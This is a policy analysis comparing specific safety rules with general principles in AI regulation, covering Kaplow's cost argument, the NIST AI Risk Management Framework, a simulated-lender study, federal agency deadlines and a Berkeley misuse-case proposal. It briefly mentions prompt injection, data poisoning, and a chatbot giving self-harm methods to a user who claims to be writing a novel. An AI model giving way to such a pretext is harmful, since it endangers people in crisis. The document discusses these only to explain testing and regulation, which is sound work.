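# Specific Safety Instructions or General Principles: Whether AI Standards Change What Developers Do

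## Principles, frameworks and specific instructions: what is being compared

Governments, standards bodies and companies publish a lot of guidance on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), most of it general. It names qualities that an AI system should have, such as safety or fairness, or stages that an organisation should follow when considering risk, and it leaves each organisation to choose its own safeguards. Critics hold that such guidance mostly produces documents, that developers need concrete examples and instructions, and that careless firms can use the vague wording to resist enforcement. Defenders answer that detailed instructions go out of date, suit some uses and not others, and teach firms to follow a checklist without thinking about risk. Lawyers and economists had much the same argument about speed limits, food plants and chemical works long before it arose over AI, and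 they made more progress in working out what the two sides disagree about.

### One duty, three wordings

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot, and somebody wants it to check first whether the chatbot gives advice on self-harm. This duty could be written as a general principle, which states an aim and lets the developer decide how to achieve it: "The developer shall take reasonable care that the chatbot does not give dangerous advice."

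A standard on dangerous advice could be an entry in a risk management framework, which sets out how an organisation should find, measure and treat risks, usually without prescribing safeguards. The best known for AI is the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The entry might read: "The organisation measures and documents the risk of dangerous advice, and treats it according to its priorities."

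Or it could be a specific instruction, which names an action, test or number so that an outsider can check whether the developer followed it: "Before each release, the developer puts the 500 questions in the annex to the chatbot. At least 495 answers must withhold the method and give the number of a crisis line." All three wordings are invented, though the last resembles a rule that Coglianese and Crum think a regulator could conceivably write (*Leashes, not guardrails*, 2025).

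| | General principle | Framework entry | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must work out what counts as reasonable, probably with lawyers and safety specialists | Can set up a process and a risk file, but must still decide how much testing is enough | Can run the test with no safety specialist on the staff |
| Auditor | Can offer an opinion, which another auditor may not share | Can confirm that the file exists and covers the risk | Can rerun the questions and count |
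| Judge | Decides after the event what reasonable care required | Can treat the file as evidence of care, but finds no level of safety in the text | Compares the score with 495 |

In the framework column, an auditor can reach a firm answer, but only about the developer's documentation. A developer who asked the chatbot five questions and recorded the results as acceptable may pass, and so may one who asked fifty thousand and then retrained the model. The specific instruction has a different weakness, because a score of 495 determines whether the developer complied even if the chatbot provides a method as soon as the user claims to be writing a novel.

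### Kaplow's argument about cost

Legal theorists call a specific provision a rule and an open-ended one a standard. A limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In this field, "standard" is ambiguous because it can also mean a technical standard, which is a document of agreed requirements or methods from a standards body. Technical standards often consist of rules in the legal sense, so "principle" is a clearer name for an open-ended provision.

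In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from principles by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, but leave courts to decide what a principle requires afterwards. Kaplow treated a law's complexity as a separate question, since a rule can run to one line or forty pages.

Kaplow's economic argument follows from this timing. Somebody has to work out what good conduct is, including how many questions to ask, on which topics and with what pass mark. With a rule, the lawmaker does that research once, before publication. With a principle, every developer who wants to know how to behave and every court that hears a dispute has to do it later. Rules therefore take more work to write, and principles take more work to follow and apply. Because a law is written once but applied repeatedly, rules become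 more worthwhile as decisions become more frequent, provided the decisions are similar enough for one rule to cover them. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily learn what it requires, whereas a principle guides only those who can predict what a court will later decide.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose the 500-question rule costs $2 million to research and write, and the reasonable-care principle costs $100,000. For each release the developer spends $5,000 on complying with the rule, or $40,000 on lawyers and specialists under the principle. One release in twenty ends in a dispute, which costs $20,000 to resolve under the rule and $320,000 under the principle; spread over all releases, that is $1,000 and $16,000. Each release therefore costs $6,000 under the rule and $56,000 under the principle, and the rule becomes cheaper when

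number of releases > (2,000,000 − 100,000) / (56,000 − 6,000) = 38.

The principle costs $660,000 at ten releases and $11.3 million at 200, while the rule costs $2.06 million and $3.2 million. If the releases fall into five kinds (a tutor for children, a medical helpline, a voice companion and so on) and each kind needs its own $2 million test, the break-even point rises to 198 releases, and at 200 the rule has almost no advantage. Rapid change has a similar effect. If the test becomes outdated every year and costs as much to redo, an industry with thirty releases a year never recovers the cost.

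The sum leaves out the harm itself, which may well be the largest item. It also assumes that everyone calculates, which Korobkin (2000) relaxed in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* by using findings from behavioural science. Even so, Kaplow's logic is useful for AI, mainly because it gives different answers for different companies. It points to principles for the handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because they make a small number of unlike decisions about a technology that keeps changing. A much larger number of firms put chatbots built on those models to ordinary uses, and the logic points to rules for them because they face nearly the same question over and over.

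### The best case for each side

The argument for principles starts from the limits of what rule-writers can foresee. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model can pick up the same discrimination from postal codes, and the ban may stop a developer from using the data that would reveal the problem. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) provides another example, perhaps unintentionally. Its first sample rule requires developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer training. The same chapter later reports research suggesting that interventions on a model's internal representations may work better for refusing harmful requests. If a legislature had enacted the sample rule, developers would have had to keep using the older method.

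Principles are also harder to evade through literal compliance. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut emissions while it lasted, and Schuett and colleagues cite the scandal as a stark case of gaming a rule. A developer could similarly train the chatbot on 500 published questions, whereas a duty of reasonable care sets no fixed test to train for.

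The simplest argument for specific instructions is that people can follow them without being experts. The US manual on laboratory biosafety specifies where to put the sinks for handwashing, and a technician can comply without knowing any theory of infection. Instructions also let firms know before they act what compliance requires, let inspectors check compliance easily, and treat every firm alike. They also make it clearer who is to blame when something goes wrong. If a firm obeys a rule and people still get hurt, the rule-writer has made a mistake, whereas under a principle the regulator and the firm can each blame the other.

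Many people who favour instructions do so because they don't trust firms to interpret a principle fairly. Schuett and colleagues share this distrust because they expect market pressure to make frontier developers underinvest in safety. But they concede that it could support either approach, since a firm that would abuse discretion under a principle would also look for loopholes in a rule. Distrust does clearly support close oversight, whichever wording a legislature chooses.

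The two forms are also compatible. Coglianese and Crum oppose fixed rules as the main approach to AI, but they accept them for well-specified dangers, such as requests for self-harm instructions. They would still expect an AI-assisted car brake to pass the ordinary brake test.

### Requiring a process

A regulator who can neither name the right safeguard nor measure the result can instead require firms to manage the risk themselves. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) calls this process-based approach "management-based" and contrasts it with rules that prescribe a technology and rules that set a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical. Prescribing a technology works when firms are similar and change slowly, and setting a result works when the regulator can measure it at reasonable cost. Where neither condition holds, firms know far more than the regulator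 does, and requiring them to plan may get them to use that knowledge. Coglianese and Crum put most of AI in this category.

The method is most developed in American food regulation. Meat inspectors had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued regulations that require each plant to analyse the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct any breach. The plant chooses the limits, and official guides give examples of hazards and responses, none of them mandatory. Inspectors may read a plant's plan and records, take their own samples, and cite a plant that ships contaminated food.

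Massachusetts took a lighter approach to toxic chemicals. Firms that use large quantities must write a plan for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify it. The firm does not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it.

Some evidence suggests that such regimes work. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2007 study by Bennear that found reduced toxic air pollution in states with prevention planning laws, and a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food plants had to adopt hazard plans. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought these strategies deserved more use but were unlikely to produce gains large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

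The standard worry about process requirements is paper compliance, in which a firm produces the policies and records but does not change the system or how it is used. Sociologists of organisations call the general pattern decoupling, meaning that an organisation adopts the formal structures outsiders expect but keeps its daily work separate from them. Firms have an incentive to do this because writing a hazard analysis takes some staff time, while acting on it may delay a product, and outsiders can see the analysis more easily than they can see how the product works. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms will probably not carry out costly plans unless the regulation is designed to give them a reason to. Paper compliance can occur without dishonesty, as when a compliance team writes an excellent risk file that the engineers never open.

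Exact wording does not solve this problem. "Write a policy on dangerous advice and review it every twelve months" is as easy to check as the 500 questions, but a firm can obey it fully without changing the chatbot. An instruction avoids the problem only if obeying it requires a mitigation, meaning a change to the system or its use that lowers the chance or severity of harm.

### Principles first, rules later

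Schuett and colleagues propose that legislatures start regulating frontier AI with high-level principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The regime should then become more rule-based as good practice emerges. Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a matter of degree that can vary between requirements. For model testing, the least specific version would require "adequate methods" of testing. A more specific one would name capability evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), describe which capabilities to test, and require developers to consider the results when deciding whether to release the model. The most specific would prescribe the whole testing regime. In 2024 they thought the science was too immature for that, partly because a model's measured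 abilities depend heavily on how skilfully testers draw them out. They were more open to specific rules on reporting, where lawmakers could already list the categories of information that developers should disclose.

They also set out the assumptions behind the proposal and accept that more rules may be better if these prove wrong. Several are plausible: the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, developers are best placed to improve them, and large companies can cope with legal uncertainty. The proposal depends most on the assumption that regulators who cannot yet write a good test can still recognise one. That may be true, since checking is often easier than inventing. But the same chapter describes regulators as short of expertise and information, and if a government enacts the principle without ever hiring qualified staff, developers end up judging their own compliance.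 The chapter sets no date for the move to rules.

### How a voluntary document gains force

Most guidance on AI risk is not binding when it is first published, but it can gain force in several ways. In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the defendant took due care, meaning the care expected of a reasonable firm in the same position, and a plaintiff can point to well-known guidance that the defendant ignored. Insurers can make cover conditional on following a document, and governments and large companies can require the same of their software suppliers. A legislature can make following a recognised framework an affirmative defence, which allows a defendant to escape liability even if the accusation is true. Lawmakers can also copy the text into binding law or, as the European Union does for certain technical standards, presume that a firm that follows the document complies with the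 legal requirements it covers.

The effect of wording depends on the setting. Specific instructions suit insurers and buyers, who want something they can check without a long investigation. Vague wording helps a defendant who raises an affirmative defence, because it is easier to claim to have followed a framework that prescribes little. It can also help when the government brings the case, because under the US principle of fair notice the state may not punish anyone under a rule too unclear for them to know what it required. Companies have raised that objection in data-security cases. But a firm that passed all 500 questions also has a strong argument that it did what the law demanded, even if its chatbot was reckless in a way that no rule-writer had thought of. A court applying reasonable care could still find against the firm.

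### From the document to less harm

A document protects people only if five things happen. Developers must know of it and adopt it. Adoption must lead to activity, such as tests or a risk register. The activity must lead to a mitigation, and the mitigation must lower harm. In the chatbot case, a firm hears of the guidance, its board endorses it, a team tests the model with the self-harm questions, engineers retrain the model after bad results, and fewer people in crisis receive a method of self-harm. Losses multiply across the steps, so if four firms in five get through each one, only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) complete all five.

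Critics of general guidance expect firms to complete the activities and paperwork it calls for without changing the product. Critics of specific instructions worry more that firms will make exactly the change the text prescribes and the harm will come from somewhere else. Awareness and adoption are the easiest to measure, because a survey can count the firms that know of or have adopted a document, but high adoption is consistent with both criticisms. Measuring how many injuries were prevented takes a comparison group or a long run of records.

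## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and what organisations do with it

The framework entry in the chatbot example is modelled on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which NIST published in January 2023. NIST is a research and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate AI companies. Legislators in Colorado and Texas have since relied on the framework in state law, and a group at Berkeley has proposed adding specific instructions to it.

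In January 2021, Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary AI risk management framework with companies and other agencies. The statute is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Congress wanted common definitions, best practices for building and assessing AI systems and mitigating their risks, and case studies of organisations using the framework. It also forbade NIST to require specific technology products or services. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the web version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

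The ban on requiring products would stop NIST from telling banks to buy a particular monitoring tool. Its wording would not stop NIST from recommending a test with a pass mark, as long as the recommendation was voluntary. Most of the framework's generality was therefore NIST's own choice.

### Four functions and 72 subcategories

NIST divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers setting up policies, roles and training. Map covers working out what an AI system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them and responding to incidents. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) splits the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe a desirable outcome in a sentence or two. Organisations may choose which ones to apply.

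About half of the subcategories (37 by a simple count) explicitly call for documentation. A few call for more than that. Under Measure 2.6, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear. Under Manage 2.4, it has a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. NIST also advises organisations to stop development and deployment when a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance when severe harm is already occurring. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so each organisation defines its own where no law or industry rule sets one.

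Manage 1.3 covers responses to the risks an organisation has decided are high priority. It describes these responses as "developed, planned, and documented", but does not name anyone who must do this. NIST lists four possible responses: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. The company with the chatbot could retrain it to withhold methods of self-harm, buy insurance, cancel the release, or release the chatbot as it is.

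A company unsure which to choose can turn to the Playbook, an online companion that NIST has presented as "a more detailed how-to". For Manage 1.3, the Playbook page NIST's *Manage* has five suggested actions:

- Observe existing legal, sector and professional standards when applying risk tolerances.
- Document procedures for acting on risks.
- Give priority to risks involving physical safety, legal liability, compliance, and harm to individuals, groups or society.
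- Identify response plans, resources and the teams responsible.
- Store the documentation in an organised, secure repository that the right people can reach.

A small company could do all of this in a week or two and have a list of risks with self-harm near the top, a responsible team and an organised repository. The team would still not know whether to retrain the model, filter its answers or add a crisis line, or how many bad answers out of 500 are too many. If the company decides to do nothing, it can follow the next subcategory, Manage 1.4, by documenting the risk it has accepted, and the Playbook suggests informing downstream businesses and users. A company that openly accepts a serious risk can therefore follow both entries without changing its product.

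The Playbook does name some techniques. Under Manage 2.2, NIST mentions differential privacy (adding statistical noise so that outsiders cannot recover one person's data), throttling (limiting how fast users can send requests) and business rules that restrict a system's outputs in certain contexts. Such rules come closest to a safeguard against advice on self-harm. However, NIST does not specify which systems need which technique or how well it must work, and it tells readers they may use whichever of the Playbook's suggestions suit them.

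In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy organisation, set out to distil NIST's recommendations into more actionable instructions. In its summary of the Manage function, EPIC still urges companies to devote resources to a transparency and accountability structure and to document key activities, which leaves the safeguards themselves for someone else to supply.

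### Why NIST left the choice open

NIST wanted one document for organisations of every size and in every sector, though their AI systems differ widely. In one of its examples, a model that improves video compression may need no human oversight, while other systems specifically require it. A universal instruction to have a person review every output would make no sense for video compression, even though it would be sensible for some decisions about people's lives.

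Measurement was another obstacle, because in 2023 NIST saw no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk across different uses. It warned that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens once people use a system. A pass mark set under those conditions might have made systems seem safer than they were. NIST also expected risk tolerances to change as systems, policies and norms changed.

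The most ambitious reason is to change organisational culture. Writing for NIST, Schwartz (2024) described the framework in *Informing an Artificial Intelligence risk aware culture* as a means of doing this "rather than providing a checklist". The hope is that teams who build and deploy AI will think harder about context and unintended effects, since people working through a checklist have less reason to look for dangers it omits.

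These are respectable reasons, but they don't all support the same amount of generality. The variety of uses counts against a single set of instructions for everyone, but not against separate instructions for customer-service chatbots or for models that score loan applications. The measurement argument is strong for dangers that nobody knows how to test for and much weaker for familiar ones. The argument from culture depends on a company's leaders. NIST concedes that using the framework will not, on its own, create the accountability, culture and incentives that effective risk management needs, and that these depend on commitment at senior levels. Companies whose executives already care about safety are therefore likely to get the most from such a document, while the critics worry mainly about the other companies.

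NIST also concedes that where people have not resolved how much risk is tolerable, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable" for mitigating AI risks. That plausibly describes a good deal of work on the most capable models.

### Two hundred suggestions for generative AI

NIST makes the framework more specific mainly through profiles, which *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes as applications of the framework to particular settings, such as hiring. Profiles can also cover a technology that many sectors share. In July 2024 NIST released one for generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. According to Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, it contains twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions. The areas include confidently stated falsehoods and help with chemical and biological weapons, and the area on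 dangerous content covers recommendations to self-harm.

The two hundred actions average about seventeen for each of the twelve areas, but this number mostly measures length rather than thoroughness. The important questions are whether an outsider could check that a company had followed an action and whether following it would change the system.

One of the actions is to set minimum performance thresholds and review them before deciding on release. An auditor could confirm that a threshold exists, but NIST gives no figure, so a company that requires 300 safe answers out of 500 has a threshold, as does one that requires 495. Another action is to test a system against named attacks, including prompt injection (text crafted to override a model's instructions) and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from). This is more useful because a developer who has never heard of these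 attacks learns what to look for. However, NIST doesn't specify how many attempts to make, how skilled the testers should be, or what result should block the release.

Such actions fall in the middle of the scale of specificity that Schuett and colleagues use for model testing. The Profile is thus specific about topics and fairly specific about activities, but rarely about results. Its length may be a drawback for a small firm. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page presents the actions as a way to manage risk in line with an organisation's own goals and priorities, so a firm with two engineers must first work out which of the 200 actions matter to it.

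### What is known about use

The framework is well known among people who work on AI governance, and some companies claim to use it. Shah, a witness at a House Oversight Committee hearing, said that NIST's guidance contains many recommendations "that we actually follow", News From The States reported. Dhiman describes the framework as widely adopted and notes that it is increasingly treated as an expected baseline by US agencies and in procurement. Neither statement shows how many companies use the framework or which parts they use. Various figures also circulate for the percentage of Fortune 500 companies (the largest American companies by revenue) that have adopted it, but they deserve no weight because they can't be traced to a survey.

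Even in a sound survey, "We use the NIST framework" could mean that a lawyer has read it, that the company has matched its existing policies to the 72 subcategories, or that engineers withdrew a product after a bad test. Only withdrawing the product is a mitigation. Some research covers the earlier steps. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kolo of mid-sized enterprises as evidence that awareness exceeds adoption.

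Neither NIST nor Simons and Broniatowski cite any study that measured the final step, whether mitigation leads to less harm. In 2023 NIST left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness. It listed nine benefits that users should expect, such as better processes, clearer documentation, a stronger culture and more information sharing, but did not include fewer injuries or wrongful decisions. Those might follow from the nine benefits, but a company could report all nine without knowing whether its customers were any safer.

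### A simulated lender

Simons and Broniatowski, two engineering researchers at George Washington University, tried to find the point where the framework stops having an effect. They simulated a consumer lender instead of observing real organisations. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play the lender's employees, gave it the NIST framework, and asked it to deal with a problem.

The model played four roles: a senior executive of the whole enterprise, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, and a "system owner" responsible for one AI system. Each role dealt with two systems. One was a conventional machine-learning model that scores the risk of a loan. The other was a copilot, a language-model assistant that helps underwriters, the staff who assess loan applications. Simons and Broniatowski combined these with three hard cases:

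- a borderline decision against an applicant, with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, with no clear cause or person accountable
- a gradual change in how staff work, with too much reliance on the system

The researchers ran each of the 24 combinations of four roles, two systems and three cases five times, which produced 120 responses. In every prompt, they asked the simulated employee to address the problem, identify mechanisms based on the framework, describe who had authority to act, connect the response to risk and state its limits.

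A language model then scored each response separately, with instructions not to reward length, polish or fluent use of NIST's vocabulary. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points on criteria such as whether the employee understood the role, identified who was responsible, produced something useful to another level of the organisation, and reached somebody with power to change the system. The researchers measured whether work could pass through the organisation by taking the lowest of four component scores, so a high score on one component could not make up for a low score on another. They separately scored how well the framework fitted the system as people actually used it.

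Two overall judgments followed. "Governance value" meant that the activity would improve the organisation's ability to see problems, make decisions or correct them. "Risk reduction" meant that the response also contained a concrete mechanism that would plausibly make harm less likely or less severe.

All 120 responses earned full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into work for that role, and identifying who was responsible for what. Only 57 received a full yes for governance value, and 22 for risk reduction. The results varied by case:

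| System and case | Governance value (of 20) | Risk reduction (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, borderline decision | 8 | 6 |
| Scoring model, lending disparity | 13 | 8 |
| Scoring model, changed work habits | 6 | 3 |
| Copilot, borderline decision | 8 | 1 |
| Copilot, lending disparity | 15 | 4 |
| Copilot, changed work habits | 7 | 0 |

Responses from higher-ranking roles produced governance value more often. All 30 from the senior executive did, compared with 18 of 30 from the line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system owner. Simons and Broniatowski interpret this to mean that the people closest to a system may notice trouble first but lack the power to pause it, while those with the power are further from the details.

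Responses achieved governance value about as often for the scoring model (27 of 60) as for the copilot (30 of 60), but they achieved risk reduction much more often for the scoring model (17 against 5). The framework fitted the scoring model fully in all 60 responses and the copilot in 33. A scoring model has thresholds, validation results and error patterns that staff can monitor and adjust. Much of the copilot's risk comes from how underwriters use it, including which facts they notice and how they word their reasons. Where the fit was incomplete, 19 copilot responses still achieved governance value, but none of those 19 achieved risk reduction.

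The study's statistical tests describe how one model answers a set of prompts. No organisation took part, so the study does not show that 18% of organisations using the framework reduce risk. Nobody has checked the scorer's judgments against those of experienced managers or against real outcomes. Some of the findings also follow closely from the scoring. A response needed a connection to authority to do well, so a simulated chief with plenty of authority had an advantage over a system owner with little. The researchers defined risk reduction as a step beyond governance value, so a response could hardly show risk reduction without governance value. They acknowledge that several of their measures moved together and should not count as separate findings.

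The study also had no comparison group. The researchers did not test how the same employees would have done with a list of specific instructions or with no document, so the results cannot establish that specific instructions would have done better.

Still, the perfect scores for local use show that a language model can turn the framework into a plausible plan for any role, every time, at almost no cost. A well-written risk file was never strong evidence that a company had taken care, and it is weaker evidence now that a language model can draft one in seconds.

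In the paper's simulation, employees understood what to do in their own jobs but often had no route to someone who could act. This is a different problem from the usual complaint, which is that the text is vague. Simons and Broniatowski therefore recommend that NIST link each activity to the decision it should improve, the person who interprets the result, the authority needed and the corrections available. This would make the guidance more specific about power inside the company, though not necessarily about technical safeguards. The two problems may overlap, because a binding instruction not to release a chatbot that scores below 495 would give a junior employee grounds to object without first persuading an executive that the risk is serious.

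### Federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

US federal agencies provide evidence from real organisations because some risk practices became compulsory for them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued requirements in 2024 under President Biden and replaced them in April 2025 under President Trump. The earlier memorandum had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects safety. The new one merged them into a single "high-impact" category, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

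A system falls into this category when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights, privacy, safety or similar interests. The National Law Review lists the main practices required for such systems: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight, continuous monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to adopt the practices or stop using the system.

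According to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, and small, time-limited pilot projects can be exempt. Agencies must track their waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly.

These practices are more specific than most of the NIST framework. An inspector can check whether an agency tested a system before using it and whether people can appeal. But the practices don't specify how much testing is enough or how thorough human review must be.

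When the deadline passed, the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists the Labor, State and Veterans Affairs departments, NASA, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency among those that had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their systems or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists the departments of Homeland Security and Justice among those that were behind.

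An agency that reclassifies a system as not high-impact may be correcting an overcautious first decision. But reclassification also lets it avoid every minimum practice, and the phrase "principal basis" leaves plenty of room to do so. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management. More precise testing instructions would not affect a system that an agency has already placed outside that category.

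Audits since then have mostly found problems with classification and records. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the Internal Revenue Service inconsistently tracked its procedures for checking data quality in high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). An inspector general at the Small Business Administration called for better classification of high-impact uses and an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

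In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* notes that the entries reveal little about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. An agency can therefore meet the inventory requirements without giving the public enough information to judge whether a tool works.

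Staffing is a separate problem that clearer wording cannot fix. Human oversight is one of the minimum practices for high-impact systems, but an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after workforce cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

The deadline got a number of agencies to finish work that a voluntary document could not have forced them to do. The audits and press reports contain much less evidence about whether the work changed the systems or protected anyone. Some legislators want to make the NIST framework itself mandatory for federal agencies, and in 2026 Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would do so. The bill's effect would depend heavily on what counted as using the framework, since organisations can now choose among its subcategories.

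### The revision and newer, narrower guidance

NIST is revising version 1.0 and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. According to a note now accompanying NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That probably affects Govern 3, which is about workforce diversity, but it doesn't make the remaining subcategories more or less specific.

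The more relevant change may come from guidance for particular settings. On 7 April 2026 NIST published a *Concept Note* by Sheh and Stanley (2026) for a profile on critical infrastructure, which would cover AI in office IT and in the control systems that run physical equipment. NIST intends the profile to guide operators towards "specific risk management practices to consider". The phrase "to consider" means operators would still choose which practices to adopt, but guidance for a narrower audience can name practices that would not make sense for everyone.

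NIST also has a catalogue of security controls, which are named safeguards such as restricting each user's access to what the job requires. In August 2025 it proposed a set of control overlays for AI, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. The proposal covered generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. These overlays could give engineers much more specific guidance than Manage 1.3 does. But they deal with security, so they would help a company protect its chatbot from intruders without specifying what the chatbot should tell a user in crisis.

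## The Berkeley proposal to add specific instructions to the NIST framework

While NIST was drafting version 1.0, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley wrote detailed passages that NIST could insert with little editing. Their paper, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022; revised 2023), is mainly concerned with catastrophic harm, but much of the text would apply equally well to an ordinary chatbot.

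NIST had acknowledged a need to move from principles to actionable guidance. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the agency lacked the resources to write all of it, in which case text supplied for free would help. But NIST's *Playbook FAQ* gives a different reason for holding back, which is that its suggestions are meant to be "specific but not too granular" so that they remain non-prescriptive. If NIST objects to fine detail, it would decline a finished procedure however good it was, even if it was short of staff.

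Following the text would be voluntary, but the four researchers expected that insurers or courts might come to treat reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of due care, as had already happened to some extent in cybersecurity.

### Four tests for actionable guidance

Barrett and colleagues set four tests for the guidance they drafted. It should be clear, allow someone to check whether an organisation has followed it, fit the way companies already manage risk, and be unlikely to be misused over the next ten years. The last test is the hardest to apply, because nobody in 2022 could know what AI developers would be doing in 2032.

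The tests also conflict with one another. The rule that a chatbot must pass 495 of 500 self-harm questions is clear and easy to check, but it is useless to a bank that scores loan applications. Barrett and colleagues conceded in a footnote that too much detail written for one industry can make guidance unusable in another. Because they were drafting text for a framework that covers every industry, this limited how specific they could be.

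One of their own sources illustrates the problem. To analyse how people might abuse a system, they recommended a procedure from OWASP, a group that publishes security guidance for web software. OWASP builds the procedure around the ten most important security risks for web applications, so the researchers had to tell AI developers to use the method but replace its most specific part, the list of risks, with a list of attacks on AI.

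### Looking for misuse, step by step

The most fully worked instruction concerns misuse cases. A use case describes what somebody will do with a product, and a misuse case describes how somebody could do harm with it or to it. The text also appears in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a letter that the four researchers and a colleague sent on 28 September 2022, a day before NIST's deadline for comments. A company following the procedure would do roughly this:

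1. Bring together staff from product development, operations, human-computer interaction, user experience, policy and ethics, and add security specialists. Researchers and people from outside the company are optional.
2. Look for misuse at every major stage, from planning and data collection through training, testing and deployment to retiring the system. Look again at key milestones or at regular intervals, such as once a year, whichever comes first.
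3. Work through published lists of attacks and failures. One is ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics against AI systems that the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. Others come from Microsoft and from NIST's own security guidance.
4. Give staff and outsiders a way to report misuse, such as a web form or hotline, and protect those who use it.
5. Decide for each case whether an adversary would be attacking the system or using the system to attack somebody else, and add the case to a list.
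6. Enter the cases in the company's threat models, risk assessments or risk register.

The researchers meant this to add detail to two subcategories of the framework's Map function. Under NIST's final version of Map 1.1, an organisation understands and documents its system's intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses, users, setting and possible impacts. Under Map 5.1, it documents how likely and how large each impact is, based on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. Neither subcategory mentions misuse or specifies who should take part or when to repeat the exercise.

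The procedure would help a small firm that has never done this kind of work. The company with the chatbot would learn that it needs a security specialist, that one meeting before launch isn't enough, and that catalogues of known attacks already exist. An auditor could check who attended, which lists they used and when they last met. Pointing to a catalogue that somebody else maintains also helps keep the procedure current, because MITRE can add a new attack to ATLAS without anyone having to amend the procedure.

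However, the procedure ends with an entry in a risk register, so a firm could hold every meeting, record forty misuse cases and ship the chatbot unchanged. The phrase "as appropriate" also recurs throughout, including in the instruction about which teams to involve, so a reluctant company could leave people out. The researchers made the activity much more specific but, like NIST, left the mitigation to the company.

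The fifth step also fits the self-harm example badly. A user in crisis who gets a method out of the chatbot by pretending to write a novel is neither attacking the system nor using it to attack somebody else. A team might not know where to put this case if it took the two categories literally, and might never think of it if it relied on catalogues of hostile attacks. Map 5.1 is vaguer but covers this harm, because it includes impacts of every kind.

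The Berkeley researchers' separate text on impacts would probably have caught the problem, since it lists harm to individuals' health and safety. It defines a "severe or catastrophic" effect using language from an existing NIST guide to security risk, with examples such as loss of life or major financial loss. It then lists conditions that could spread harm across society: the same failure occurring in several essential services at once, many dangerous uses beyond the intended one, or a system that pursues a badly chosen goal. The researchers argued that NIST had a precedent for asking about catastrophe, because its cybersecurity guidance already did so indirectly.

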